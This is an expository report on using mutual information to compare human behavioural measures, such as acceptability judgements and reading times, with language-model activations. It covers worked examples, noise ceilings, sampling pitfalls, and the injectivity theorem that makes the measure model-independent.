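# Mutual information between human behaviour and the internal activations of AI models

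## The quantity and the question it is meant to answer

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. This report examines a proposal to use it to compare people with AI models. A researcher gives people and a model the same material, records something the people do (a rating, a reading time, the pitch of a spoken word), records the numbers the model computes internally, and estimates how many bits each record carries about the other. The aim is to measure how closely the model's internals correspond to people, even when the two records have no common format, as with a reading time and a vector of several thousand numbers. The mathematics dates from 1948 and is not in dispute, but estimating the quantity from real data and deciding what a given value means are both difficult.

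### A worked case

Linguists often ask native speakers whether a sentence sounds acceptable. Suppose people read a list of English sentences, some well formed and some garbled, and answer yes or no to each. The sentence is the stimulus, S, and the answer is the human variable, H. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, processes the same sentences. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called its activations, A. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use only one number from that vector (a "unit") and record only whether it is on or off.

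This is a simplification, but not an extreme one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The probes still worked well with only 0.01% of the neurons, or about ten. Human judgments are noisier than one might expect. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), five linguistics PhD students judged 200 sentences from a published corpus and agreed with its labels 86.1% of the time on average. This noise limits how much information any model variable could share with people's answers.

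Now suppose that people accept half of the sentences, and that the unit is on for 80% of the sentences they accept and 20% of those they reject, so it is on for half of the sentences overall.

| | Unit on | Unit off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| People reject | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The four inner numbers are the joint distribution, p(h,a), the probability of each combination of answer and unit state. The totals are the marginal distributions, p(h) and p(a). Dividing each cell by its column total gives the conditional distribution, p(h|a). For example, when the unit is on, the probability that people accept the sentence is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8.

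Entropy is the average uncertainty of a variable. For the human variable it is

H(H) = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h).

H followed by brackets means entropy, and H alone means the human variable. Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2, or in nats (about 1.44 bits each) if they are natural. Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, explain entropy through a guessing game. Someone who knows the probabilities and asks the best possible yes/no questions needs, on average, between H(H) and H(H) + 1 questions to find the value. A yes/no answer has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. If people accepted nine sentences in ten, the entropy would fall to 0.469 bits, because guessing "accept" would usually be right.

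Conditional entropy, H(H|A), is the average uncertainty that remains about the answer once the state of the unit is known. In the example the remaining odds are 80 to 20 whichever state the unit is in, so

H(H|A) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

I(H;A) = H(H) − H(H|A) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

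An equivalent formula works directly from the table:

I(H;A) = Σ p(h,a) log₂ [ p(h,a) / (p(h) p(a)) ].

The denominator, p(h)p(a), is the probability each cell would have if the answer and the unit were independent, which here is 0.25 everywhere. Each matching cell therefore contributes log₂(0.40/0.25) = 0.678, and each mismatching cell contributes log₂(0.10/0.25) = −1.322. Weighting these by the probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278 again. *Quantifying information in structural representations* (Mann, 2025) calls these individual logarithms by their standard name, pointwise mutual information. They can be negative, but their average over the joint distribution cannot, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. The formula is symmetric in h and a, so the unit carries as much information about the answer as the answer carries about the unit.

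### Dependence is different from agreement

Agreement of 80% gives only 0.278 bits of information out of a possible 1. An example from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which introduced the quantity as the "rate of transmission", shows why. A channel carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, of which 1 in 100 arrives wrong. Although 990 symbols a second are correct, the channel transmits only 919 bits, because the receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong. If noise makes the output unrelated to the input, half the symbols are still correct by chance but the channel transmits no information, which is why 50% agreement on a balanced question gives zero bits.

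If we swap the two columns of the table, so that the unit tends to be off for the sentences people accept, agreement drops to 20% but the mutual information is still 0.278 bits. The remaining odds are now 20 to 80 instead of 80 to 20, which leaves the conditional entropy at 0.722 bits. Anyone who knew the table could read "off" as "acceptable" and predict people's judgements as well as before. Mutual information measures how strongly the two variables depend on each other, regardless of how their states are labelled.

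Agreement can also be high when the mutual information is zero. If people accept 90% of the sentences and the unit is on for every sentence, the two agree 90% of the time, but the unit carries no information about people's judgements because its state never varies.

Mutual information stays the same when labels are swapped, and whether that is desirable depends on the question. It seems right for a unit inside a network, because nothing in the network's design requires "on" to mean "good sentence", and later layers can use either convention equally well. It would be badly wrong for a model's final verdicts, because a model that called every acceptable sentence unacceptable, and every unacceptable sentence acceptable, would score a perfect 1 bit. Counting matching answers is a better way to test whether a model gives the same answers as people.

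### What processing can and cannot do

One theorem governs most of what follows from these definitions. The data-processing inequality holds that no processing of a variable can increase the information it carries about another. Formally, if someone computes Z from A, with or without added randomness but without any further access to H, then

I(H;Z) ≤ I(H;A).

Latham and Roudi give a short proof. Learning an extra variable cannot raise average uncertainty, so H(H|Z) ≥ H(H|A,Z). Once A is known, Z gives no further information about H, so H(H|A,Z) = H(H|A). Hence H(H|Z) ≥ H(H|A), and subtracting both sides from H(H) gives the inequality.

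In the worked case, the on/off reading is a crude summary of the unit's actual value, which is one entry in the layer's whole vector. The full vector therefore shares at least 0.278 bits with people's answers and may share far more. Similarly, if each yes or no is a cut-off applied to a finer rating, that rating shares at least as much information with the activations as the yes or no does. When H has a finite number of values, H(H|A) cannot be negative, so I(H;A) cannot exceed H(H). A yes/no answer therefore shares at most 1 bit with a model's activations, however many of them the researcher records.

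The inequality also explains why relabelling does not change mutual information. Suppose f is injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output. By the inequality, f(A) carries no more information about H than A does. Since A can be recovered from f(A), A also carries no more than f(A), so the two amounts are equal. Swapping "on" and "off" is the simplest such map. Rotating a vector of activations, stretching it, or passing it through an invertible nonlinear function also leaves its mutual information with the human variable unchanged.

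### Why one might want such a measure

The usual statistic for relating two variables is the Pearson correlation, which captures only the linear part of a relationship. Suppose a unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and people accept a sentence exactly when the value is 0. The correlation between the unit and the answer is zero, but their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer, because the unit's value determines the answer. We don't know in advance whether models linearly encode what people respond to, so a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships is appealing.

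Mutual information also doesn't require the variables to share coordinates, or even to be numerical. Mann illustrates this with a light whose colour depends on the toss of a coin. Calculating a correlation requires assigning numbers to the colours, and with three colours there is no natural way to do so, but mutual information depends only on the probabilities. The choice of scale matters in practice in work on acceptability. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which the best model, a recurrent neural network, predicted crowdsourced acceptability ratings with a Pearson correlation of 0.53. To get reasonable correlations, the experimenters first had to convert the log probabilities that the models assigned to sentences into acceptability scores. If such a conversion only stretches or squeezes the scale, it can change a correlation considerably without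 changing the mutual information.

Mutual information also has a meaningful unit, the bit. The 0.278 bits mean that the model unit removes 28% of the uncertainty in a 1-bit answer. If one pair of variables is independent of another pair, the information in the two pairs together is the sum of the two amounts. Bits also work for continuous variables such as reading times, with integrals replacing the sums. Identifying a continuous value exactly would take infinitely many yes/no questions, but Latham and Roudi point out that a second variable can still save a finite number of them, and that number is the mutual information.

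Researchers who compare people with models mostly use tools other than mutual information. One is linear regression, in which the researcher fits a linear map from the model's activations to the human measurements and then correlates its predictions with the real values. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) uses such a correlation to score models against recordings of brain activity. Another is representational similarity analysis, which *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. For each system, the researcher computes how dissimilar the responses to each pair of stimuli are, and then correlates the two resulting tables. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) lists this method alongside mutual information because neither needs a map between the two systems. According to *Bridging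 Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026), the result of linear regression is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation of the activations, while that of representational similarity analysis is unchanged only by rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. Mutual information is unchanged by every invertible transformation, so it is the most general of the three but also the least informative about how a model arranges the information it carries.

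### Two terms that need care

"Cross-structural mutual information" is a descriptive label for I(H;A) when H comes from people and A from inside a model. It is not an established term, and searching for it will not turn up a research field. But earlier papers have used mutual information to study model internals. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) used it to measure how strongly single hidden units are associated with particular words or grammatical constructions. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) applied it to a model's representations of the same concept in different languages, and found that it rose and fell much as a correlation-based score did. Mutual information is the more general measure, but it does not always lead to a different conclusion.

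The label is also easy to confuse with "cross mutual information", which is a different quantity. *Cross Mutual Information* (Gohil, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average of log [ q(x,y) / (q(x) q(y)) ] over samples from a distribution p, where q is a separate reference distribution. It measures how strongly a relationship learned from one set of data appears in another. It equals ordinary mutual information when p and q are the same. Otherwise it can be negative, and the data-processing inequality fails for it, so none of the reasoning above about floors and relabelling applies to it.

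"Alignment" causes more confusion. In AI safety the word usually refers to value alignment, the goal of building models that act in keeping with human values. In cognitive science and neuroscience, representational alignment means the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. Muttenthaler and colleagues distinguish this from both value alignment and behavioural alignment, which concerns outputs. They illustrate the difference between representational and behavioural alignment with two sorting algorithms that put a list in the same order by very different steps. Here "alignment" means only correspondence between human and model variables. It is an open question whether this correspondence has any bearing on values. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that it might, citing work that finds directions in a model's activations related to honesty and manipulates them to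 make the model more honest. This support is rather indirect, since one can steer a model this way without comparing its activations to anything measured in people.

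## Choosing and pairing the human and model variables

In the acceptability example, the human variable was a yes or no and the model variable was one unit, either on or off. With real data, the researcher has to choose both variables and decide how to pair them. These choices determine what the estimate measures and limit how large it can be.

### Two designs

The acceptability example has a common-stimulus design: people and the model respond to the same material. Comparisons based on word ratings or reading times work the same way. The people never see the activations and the model never sees the people's answers, so the two can depend on each other only through the stimulus. Since the model computes A from S, the data-processing inequality gives

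I(H;A) ≤ I(H;S).

The researcher pairs everyone who reads a given sentence with the same activations. If everyone reads the same texts, a trait that varies only from person to person shares no information with the activations, however precisely it is measured. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) reports that scores based on words read per minute were very stable, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 between halves of the data in two datasets. Such a score would still share zero bits with the activations if all participants read the same texts.

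In the authored-text design, the model reads what a person wrote or said, and the human variable is a feature of the text or of its author. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) lists variables for each word of recorded speech, including the word's duration, the pauses around it, and its dependency length, which is the number of words between it and the word it grammatically depends on. Dependency length is determined by the text the model reads, which greatly affects the exact value of the mutual information. The text doesn't determine duration, pauses or pitch, because a speaker can say the same sentence in many ways.

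Some work on human-written text uses a language model and reports results in bits, but does not include the model's activations as a variable. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, studied 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. They calculated how much better a language model predicts one speaker's words when it can take the other's into account. The figure was 1.70 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) from persuader to listener, and 0.05 in the other direction. These bits describe the dependence between two people's words, and the model only supplies the probabilities used to calculate it.

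### What to record from people

The simplest human variables are judgments on a fixed scale. Psychologists have collected them for thousands of words in datasets known as word norms. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) used two of these datasets. For the Lancaster norms, people rated 39,707 English words from 0 to 5 for how strongly they experience each through senses such as taste and touch. The Glasgow norms cover properties such as arousal and concreteness for 5,553 words. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) used 58 word features, including how long people take to decide whether a string of letters is a word. Its measures of word frequency and of the variety of contexts a word appears in come from collections of text, not people's responses, so high mutual information between these measures and a model's activations would be weak evidence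 of how people react to words.

In sentence-completion tasks, people read the start of a text and supply the next word. One dataset in Picozzi (2026), *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, has 64,000 responses at 640 positions, or 100 per position. A researcher can use the individual responses or compute the share of people who gave the word that actually follows. The share is easier to handle, but it moves in steps of one percentage point and can be zero for both unlikely and nearly impossible words.

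Matching reading times to words takes more care, because a difficult word often slows the reader on the words after it. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) therefore controlled for the length and frequency of the two preceding words. In one dataset in *Clozing the Gap* (2026), each reading time is instead the total for the target word and the next two. That study also dropped the first and last words of sentences and any self-paced reading time above three seconds. Taking the logarithm of a reading time leaves the mutual information unchanged, but filtering and summing do not.

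The researcher must also decide whether to average over people. Averaging greatly reduces noise and suits questions about what people have in common, but it hides differences that may matter. In *TUX* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2026), 241 people and 200 language-model agents, each agent with an assigned personality profile, placed the same cues on a slider from −100 to +100 (for example, "beach" between calm and crowded). People's placements were closer to those of the agent with the most similar profile than to those of a random agent, although the effect was small (0.27 standard deviations). *TUX* compared only answers. Comparing activations with individuals in this way would require giving the model some information about each person, such as a personality profile, because otherwise its activations would be the same for everyone.

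### What to record from the model

A language model computes one vector per token at every layer, so the researcher has to choose a layer, a position and a way of combining positions. Many studies take the last layer by default, which is often a poor choice. Tikhomirova and Wulff used linear regression to predict their 58 features from each layer of ten models, and scored each layer by how much better it predicted the real values than shuffled ones. The last layer was not the best for any feature in any model. Early layers best predicted word frequency, while later layers best predicted emotional tone and concreteness.

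The best layer also depends on the human measure. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) compared activations with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the word that occurs. Activations from early layers predicted the first moments of looking at a word better than surprisal did, but surprisal predicted total reading time better. According to *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), earlier work found that within a model family, surprisal from larger models fits reading times worse. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) attributes such results to using only final layers, since surprisal from internal layers fits as well or better.

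All of these findings concern what a fairly simple regression can predict, which behaves differently from exact mutual information. A model computes each layer from the one before, so a later layer's vectors, taken over all tokens, cannot carry more information about H than an earlier layer's. The information at a single token can still rise with depth, because the model moves information between positions.

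In a GPT-style model, which reads in one direction, each token's vector reflects only the tokens up to that point, so only the last vector can reflect the whole sentence. Any token's vector can do so in a bidirectional model such as BERT. This matters when a study reduces a sentence to one vector. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) used models to predict brain responses to short passages. When they used the last token's vector, one-directional transformers did significantly better than bidirectional ones in 51.1% of the pairwise comparisons. When they averaged or summed over tokens, that figure fell below 10%.

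Summing the token activations has its own drawback because the sum reveals the length of the sentence. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) traced this to a nonlinear step in the first layer of a GPT-2 model with random weights. The step gives every token's vector a positive average component, so the sum grows with the number of tokens. This untrained model predicted brain responses, but sentence length and position accounted for its success. Summed activations would likewise share information with whole-sentence reading times simply because both increase with sentence length.

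Averaging avoids this, but a few extreme tokens can dominate the average. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that the first token and some final punctuation had vectors orders of magnitude larger than the rest in most of the models they examined. These tokens inflated the results until the researchers excluded them.

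For single words, the surrounding text matters too. Tikhomirova and Wulff presented words alone, in a fixed question, or in 50 natural sentences whose vectors they averaged. Adding context improved the score for every feature, and the differences between methods were about as large as those between models. It seems sensible to report results for more than one choice, as *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) does for last-token and averaged vectors.

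### Single units and whole layers

Rotating a layer's axes leaves I(H;A) unchanged for the whole layer but can change the information in each unit. Suppose a layer has two independent units, A₁ and A₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and people accept a sentence exactly when A₁ is +1. The first unit carries 1 bit about the answer and the second carries none. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new units (A₁ + A₂)/√2 and (A₁ − A₂)/√2. Each new unit is zero half of the time, when it gives no information about the answer. The rest of the time, its sign determines the answer. Each new unit therefore carries half a bit, while the pair still carries 1 bit.

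The amounts of information in individual units also need not sum to the total. If people accept a sentence when A₁ and A₂ match, neither original unit alone carries any information about their response, but each rotated unit carries the full bit.

Unit-by-unit values are therefore meaningful only if a model's own axes are special. Picozzi points out that a model's behaviour doesn't single out any set of axes, since a network with rotated or stretched activations can compute the same outputs. Training might still favour some axes, and de Varda and colleagues tested this in 12 language models. For each linguistic feature, they found the unit that correlated with it most strongly on one set of stimuli and measured that unit's correlation on another set. They repeated this after random rotations and after a rotation fitted to make the match as close as possible. The table gives the correlations,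 averaged over models.

| Feature | Gain of own axes over random axes | Models with a gain | Correlation after fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inflection of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammatical well-formedness | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Correct category for a noun | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Ratings of sensory experience | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Ratings of emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

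A model's own axes line up with these features slightly but consistently better than random axes do, and much worse than the fitted ones. De Varda and colleagues call the model's own axes "partially canonical". Most of their advantage over random axes seems to come from training. When the researchers compared pairs of models that differed only in their random seed, this advantage was close to zero before training and grew during training in all five model sizes. A possible cause is the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately.

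Only the last two rows use ratings from people, and a correlation would miss a unit that responds nonlinearly to a feature. Still, the results suggest that searching through single units will find some of the layer's information about the feature but miss most of it.

### Why the row count overstates the sample

The effective sample in a reading-time dataset is smaller than the row count, because rows from the same story or person repeat part of each other's information. Words from one story share a topic and style, and one person's responses share that person's habits, such as reading slowly or avoiding the ends of a scale. The Natural Stories data used in *Human-like fleeting memory* come from 181 people and 10,256 words, which would make nearly 1.9 million rows if everyone read everything. But there are activations for only 10,256 words, which come from ten stories. The Dundee Corpus has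 51,500 words but only ten readers.

For measurements in sequence, Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, use a formula for the effective sample size. In the present notation, with a single activation as A and n rows, it is

n_eff ≈ 1 + n / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − u/n) r_H(u) r_A(u)],

where r_H(u) is the correlation between values of H that are u steps apart, r_A(u) is the same for A, and the sum runs from u = 1 to n − 1. If both correlations are 0.9 at one step and decay as 0.9ᵘ, then 1,000 rows are worth about 106 independent ones. If either series has no such correlation, nothing is lost. The formula applies to linear correlation, and Cliff and colleagues extend the approach to mutual information between Gaussian variables. On brain-imaging data, they found that a standard test for mutual information gave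 false positives over 80% of the time when it should have done so 5% of the time.

Dependence between rows also makes the usual check on held-out data unreliable. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline with no linguistic content, which gave similar vectors to neighbouring sentences and unrelated vectors to different passages. When they assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, this baseline predicted brain responses as well as or better than GPT-2 XL, and in the passage data it accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. When they held out whole passages, the baseline's score fell to zero. In the passage data, the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers also largely reversed, with correlations of −0.60 to −0.86 between layer scores under the two splits. A flexible mutual information estimator could similarly score well on randomly held-out rows by learning to recognise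 the passage. Holding out whole texts is safer, or whole people if the claim is about new people.

### The limit set by human noise

The mutual information between a human response and the model's activations can't exceed the entropy of the response. For a yes/no answer, the entropy is at most 1 bit. For a rating with six possible values, such as those in the Lancaster norms, it is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits if people use all six values equally often, and less otherwise. Conde and colleagues note that the ratings for taste and smell cluster at the low end. If 90% of ratings were 0 and the rest were split equally among the other five values, the entropy would be 0.70 bits.

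Averaging raises this limit. The mean of 25 six-point ratings can take 126 values, which allows almost 7 bits, but much of that is noise. Conde and colleagues similarly argue that the difference between ratings of 1.01 and 1.02 has no psychological meaning.

Noise sets a tighter limit. Suppose that H = s(S) + ε, where s(S) is the part of the response that the stimulus determines and ε is independent noise. Let ρ be the fraction of the variance of H that s(S) accounts for. If both parts are Gaussian, the calculation is short, because a Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πev) in nats. Writing σ_s² and σ_ε² for the two variances,

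I(H;A) ≤ I(H;S) = ½ ln[2πe(σ_s² + σ_ε²)] − ½ ln(2πeσ_ε²) = −½ ln(1 − ρ).

The limit is 0.35 nats (half a bit) at ρ = 0.5 and 1.15 nats at ρ = 0.9. It still holds if the noise is Gaussian but the other variables are not, because no distribution with the same variance has more entropy than a Gaussian. If the noise is far from Gaussian, the true limit can be higher than the formula gives. This is likely with raw reading times, which have a long tail of slow responses, and taking their logarithms first should help.

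Researchers can estimate ρ from split-half reliability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) describes the procedure for ratings of images by 25 people. The researchers divided the people at random into groups of 12 and 13, computed each image's mean rating in each group, and correlated the two sets of means. They did this 20 times. Each half has about twice the noise variance of the full average, so the correlation r between halves is too low. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects it:

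ρ = 2r / (1 + r).

If r is 0.8, then ρ is 0.89 and the limit is 1.10 nats, or 1.58 bits.

The square root of ρ is the highest correlation any model could reach with the average ratings, while ρ is the largest share of their variance it could explain. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, cite work showing that researchers often confuse the two. The information limit uses ρ. When ρ is 0.5, the limit is 0.35 nats, but using the square root by mistake would give 0.61.

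The limit on mutual information depends on how many responses are averaged. If the stimulus explains 20% of the variance of one person's rating, the limit is 0.11 nats for one rating and 0.99 nats for the mean of 25. It keeps growing as more people take part, so raw values from studies with different numbers of raters are not comparable. The limit can be low for brain recordings. In one experiment that de Varda and colleagues used, even the most reliable voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) had an average correlation of only 0.089 between sessions, which limits the mutual information to about 0.05 nats for one session and 0.13 nats for an average of three.

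These limits are also estimates, and Maier and colleagues found that the common methods can set them too low. One method estimates noise from the variance across repetitions. When the repetitions come from people who differ consistently in how they respond, it treats those differences as noise, even though the same group would produce them again, and so sets the limit too low. If an estimate of I(H;A) exceeds the limit, the error may be in the estimator or in the limit.

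## What the exact value would be if the model loses nothing

When people and a model respond to the same text, I(H;A) cannot exceed I(H;S), the information that the text carries about people's responses. If the activations preserve everything about the text, the two are equal. This is the main theoretical difficulty for the proposed measure, because I(H;S) does not depend on the model.

The equality follows from the earlier point that injective maps preserve mutual information. If the map f from texts to activations is injective, its inverse f⁻¹ recovers the text from the vector, and so

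I(H;S) = I(H;f⁻¹(A)) ≤ I(H;A) ≤ I(H;S).

If the model is injective, its activations A keep all the information in the input S, so I(H;A) = I(H;S). This value is the same for every injective model and every injective layer within a model, whether the weights are random or trained.

In the acceptability example, suppose that half of the sentences are well formed and half are garbled, and that nine people in ten accept each well-formed sentence and reject each garbled one. People's answers have an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.469 bits remain once the sentence is known, so I(H;S) is 0.531 bits. The single on/off unit carried 0.278 bits, but the full vector carries all 0.531 bits at every injective layer of every model, including a model never trained on English. Similarly, when ratings consist of a Gaussian signal plus Gaussian noise, −½ ln(1 − ρ) is the exact value for all of these models rather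 than just an upper limit. Because the value is the same for every model, it can't show which one is more like people.

This happens because invertible recoding does not change mutual information, a property that made the measure attractive. An injective layer is an invertible recoding of the text.

### The argument from linguistic probing

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* about probes that predict linguistic labels, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's vectors. They assumed that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context, arguing that a coincidence is vanishingly unlikely because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. Under this assumption, BERT's vectors for a sentence hold exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does. We would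 therefore learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT's representations.

The same reasoning led them to reject the common advice to keep probes simple. If a probe assigns probability q(t|r) to the label t given the vector r, then

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − E[−log q(t|r)],

where T is the label, R is the vector and E is the average over the data. The better the probe predicts, the closer this lower bound comes to the true value, so someone who wants the mutual information should use the best probe available, however complex.

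Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far estimates can stray from the exact quantity. The researchers compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In English, the part-of-speech labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which 0.23 bits remained when the probe used BERT's vectors and 0.39 when it used fastText's. In Turkish the order was reversed, with 0.36 bits remaining for BERT and 0.23 for fastText. BERT did worse than fastText in six of the eleven languages. Under the uniqueness assumption, the exact values cannot favour fastText, because BERT's vector identifies the word and so carries at least as much information as any fixed vector for that word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from a finite training set. If so, the estimates partly reflect how hard the information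 is to extract.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that the network gives every sentence its own vector. Counting shows that there are enough possible vectors, but not that the network keeps the sentences distinct. Attention blends the vectors of many tokens, normalisation discards some of each vector's statistics, and training might merge texts that should be continued the same way.

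### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, replaced the assumption with a proof for GPT-style models, known as decoder-only transformers. They showed that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different final-layer vectors at the last token. The conditions are:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of the prompt are finite.
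- The model's components are real-analytic, which means roughly that a power series describes each of them around every point.
- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof begins by fixing two prompts and treating the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic because the model's components are real-analytic. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a plane has no area. So the two prompts share the same vector either for all weights or only for a set of weights with no volume.

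A single setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in the last token, some weights reduce the last vector to that token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they differ earlier, some weights make an attention head attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the weights that fail to separate at least one pair still have zero volume in total, and random initialisation avoids them with probability one.

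We still need to show that training doesn't move the weights into the bad set. A gradient step is locally invertible except on a set of zero volume, so it can't map a region with positive volume into a set with none. The same is true of any finite number of steps.

Someone would have to build an exception deliberately, for instance by giving two vocabulary items identical embeddings, so that swapping one for the other does not change the activations. The analyticity condition is also realistic, since all 18 well-known models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use activation functions that satisfy it. ReLU, an older function that sets negative inputs to zero, does not.

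The training condition is less realistic, since developers usually train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the result to Adam and to the last-token vector at each layer, provided that some setting of the weights makes that layer injective. The input embeddings do not meet this condition, because before attention, two prompts of equal length that end in the same token have the same last vector. The extension also assumes exact real arithmetic and excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are both common in practice. For models in actual use, the theorem is a strong reason to expect injectivity but does not quite guarantee it, so direct tests still matter.

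### Collision tests and recovered prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two vectors as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions at any layer of the six models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. The closest pairs that they inspected were nearly identical pieces of code that differed only in trailing line breaks. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions. These samples are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, but much larger than any set of sentences that psychologists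 have shown to people.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations, using an algorithm called SIPIT that takes the vectors at every position of one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. The theorem guarantees that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but SIPIT can't recover the prompt from that vector alone, and they leave an efficient way of doing so to future work.

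In a follow-up, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) searched for each token by adjusting a continuous vector until the model reproduced the observed activation, then chose a nearby token. With ten-token prompts and GPT-2 Small, they recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly at their standard setting and 97.5% when they searched for longer and checked more candidates. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the methods. Słowikowski and Majewski's method failed mostly on very common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma. The embeddings of these tokens are so close together that a tiny error selects the wrong one. The activations do distinguish these tokens, but only by small differences, which exact mutual information counts in full.

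*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from the last vector to the model's output, showing that the probabilities the model assigns to all possible next tokens almost surely identify the prompt. Surprisal uses only one of those probabilities and is not guaranteed to identify the prompt.

### When the model reads a person's own words

The consequences are starkest in the authored-text design. Suppose H is a feature that a researcher computes from the text, such as its length or its number of passive verbs. The text then determines H, and injective activations determine the text, so H(H|A) = 0 and

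I(H;A) = H(H).

If 30% of the messages in a collection contain a question, the presence of a question has an entropy of 0.881 bits. Its mutual information with the activations of any injective model is also exactly 0.881 bits, even if the model has learned nothing about questions. The figure depends only on how common questions are, so it isn't evidence of human-like processing.

The text does not fully determine some features, such as the pitch of a spoken word or the author's age. For these, I(H;A) is below the entropy of H, but it still does not depend on the model. It equals the information about H that an ideal reader could get from the words. That value may be worth knowing as a fact about how people write and speak.

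### Continuous inputs and the information bottleneck

Because text is discrete, I(H;S) is finite when H is a function of the text and the texts have finite entropy. With sound or images, which researchers usually treat as continuous, the exact value can be infinite. Suppose a speech model receives a recording and H is the pitch of a word measured from the same recording. If the activations determine the pitch exactly, I(H;S) is infinite, because specifying a continuous value exactly takes infinitely many bits. Sorting the pitches into eight equally common ranges gives 3 bits and sorting them into 64 gives 6, so the result depends on how many ranges the researcher chooses. Noise in H can keep the exact value finite. For example, a listener's rating of the same recording shares only finite information with the activations if the rating contains Gaussian noise.

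The same problem arose in a dispute about deep learning. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby estimated how much information each layer of a small network carried about the input, using 4,096 input patterns and sorting each unit's activation into 30 bins. The estimates rose early in training and then fell. The two researchers called the fall "compression" and argued that it explains why networks perform well on new data, a view that became known as the information bottleneck theory of deep learning. In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues replaced the network's tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, with ReLU units, and the compression disappeared from all but the last layer. Each side then questioned how the other had estimated the information.

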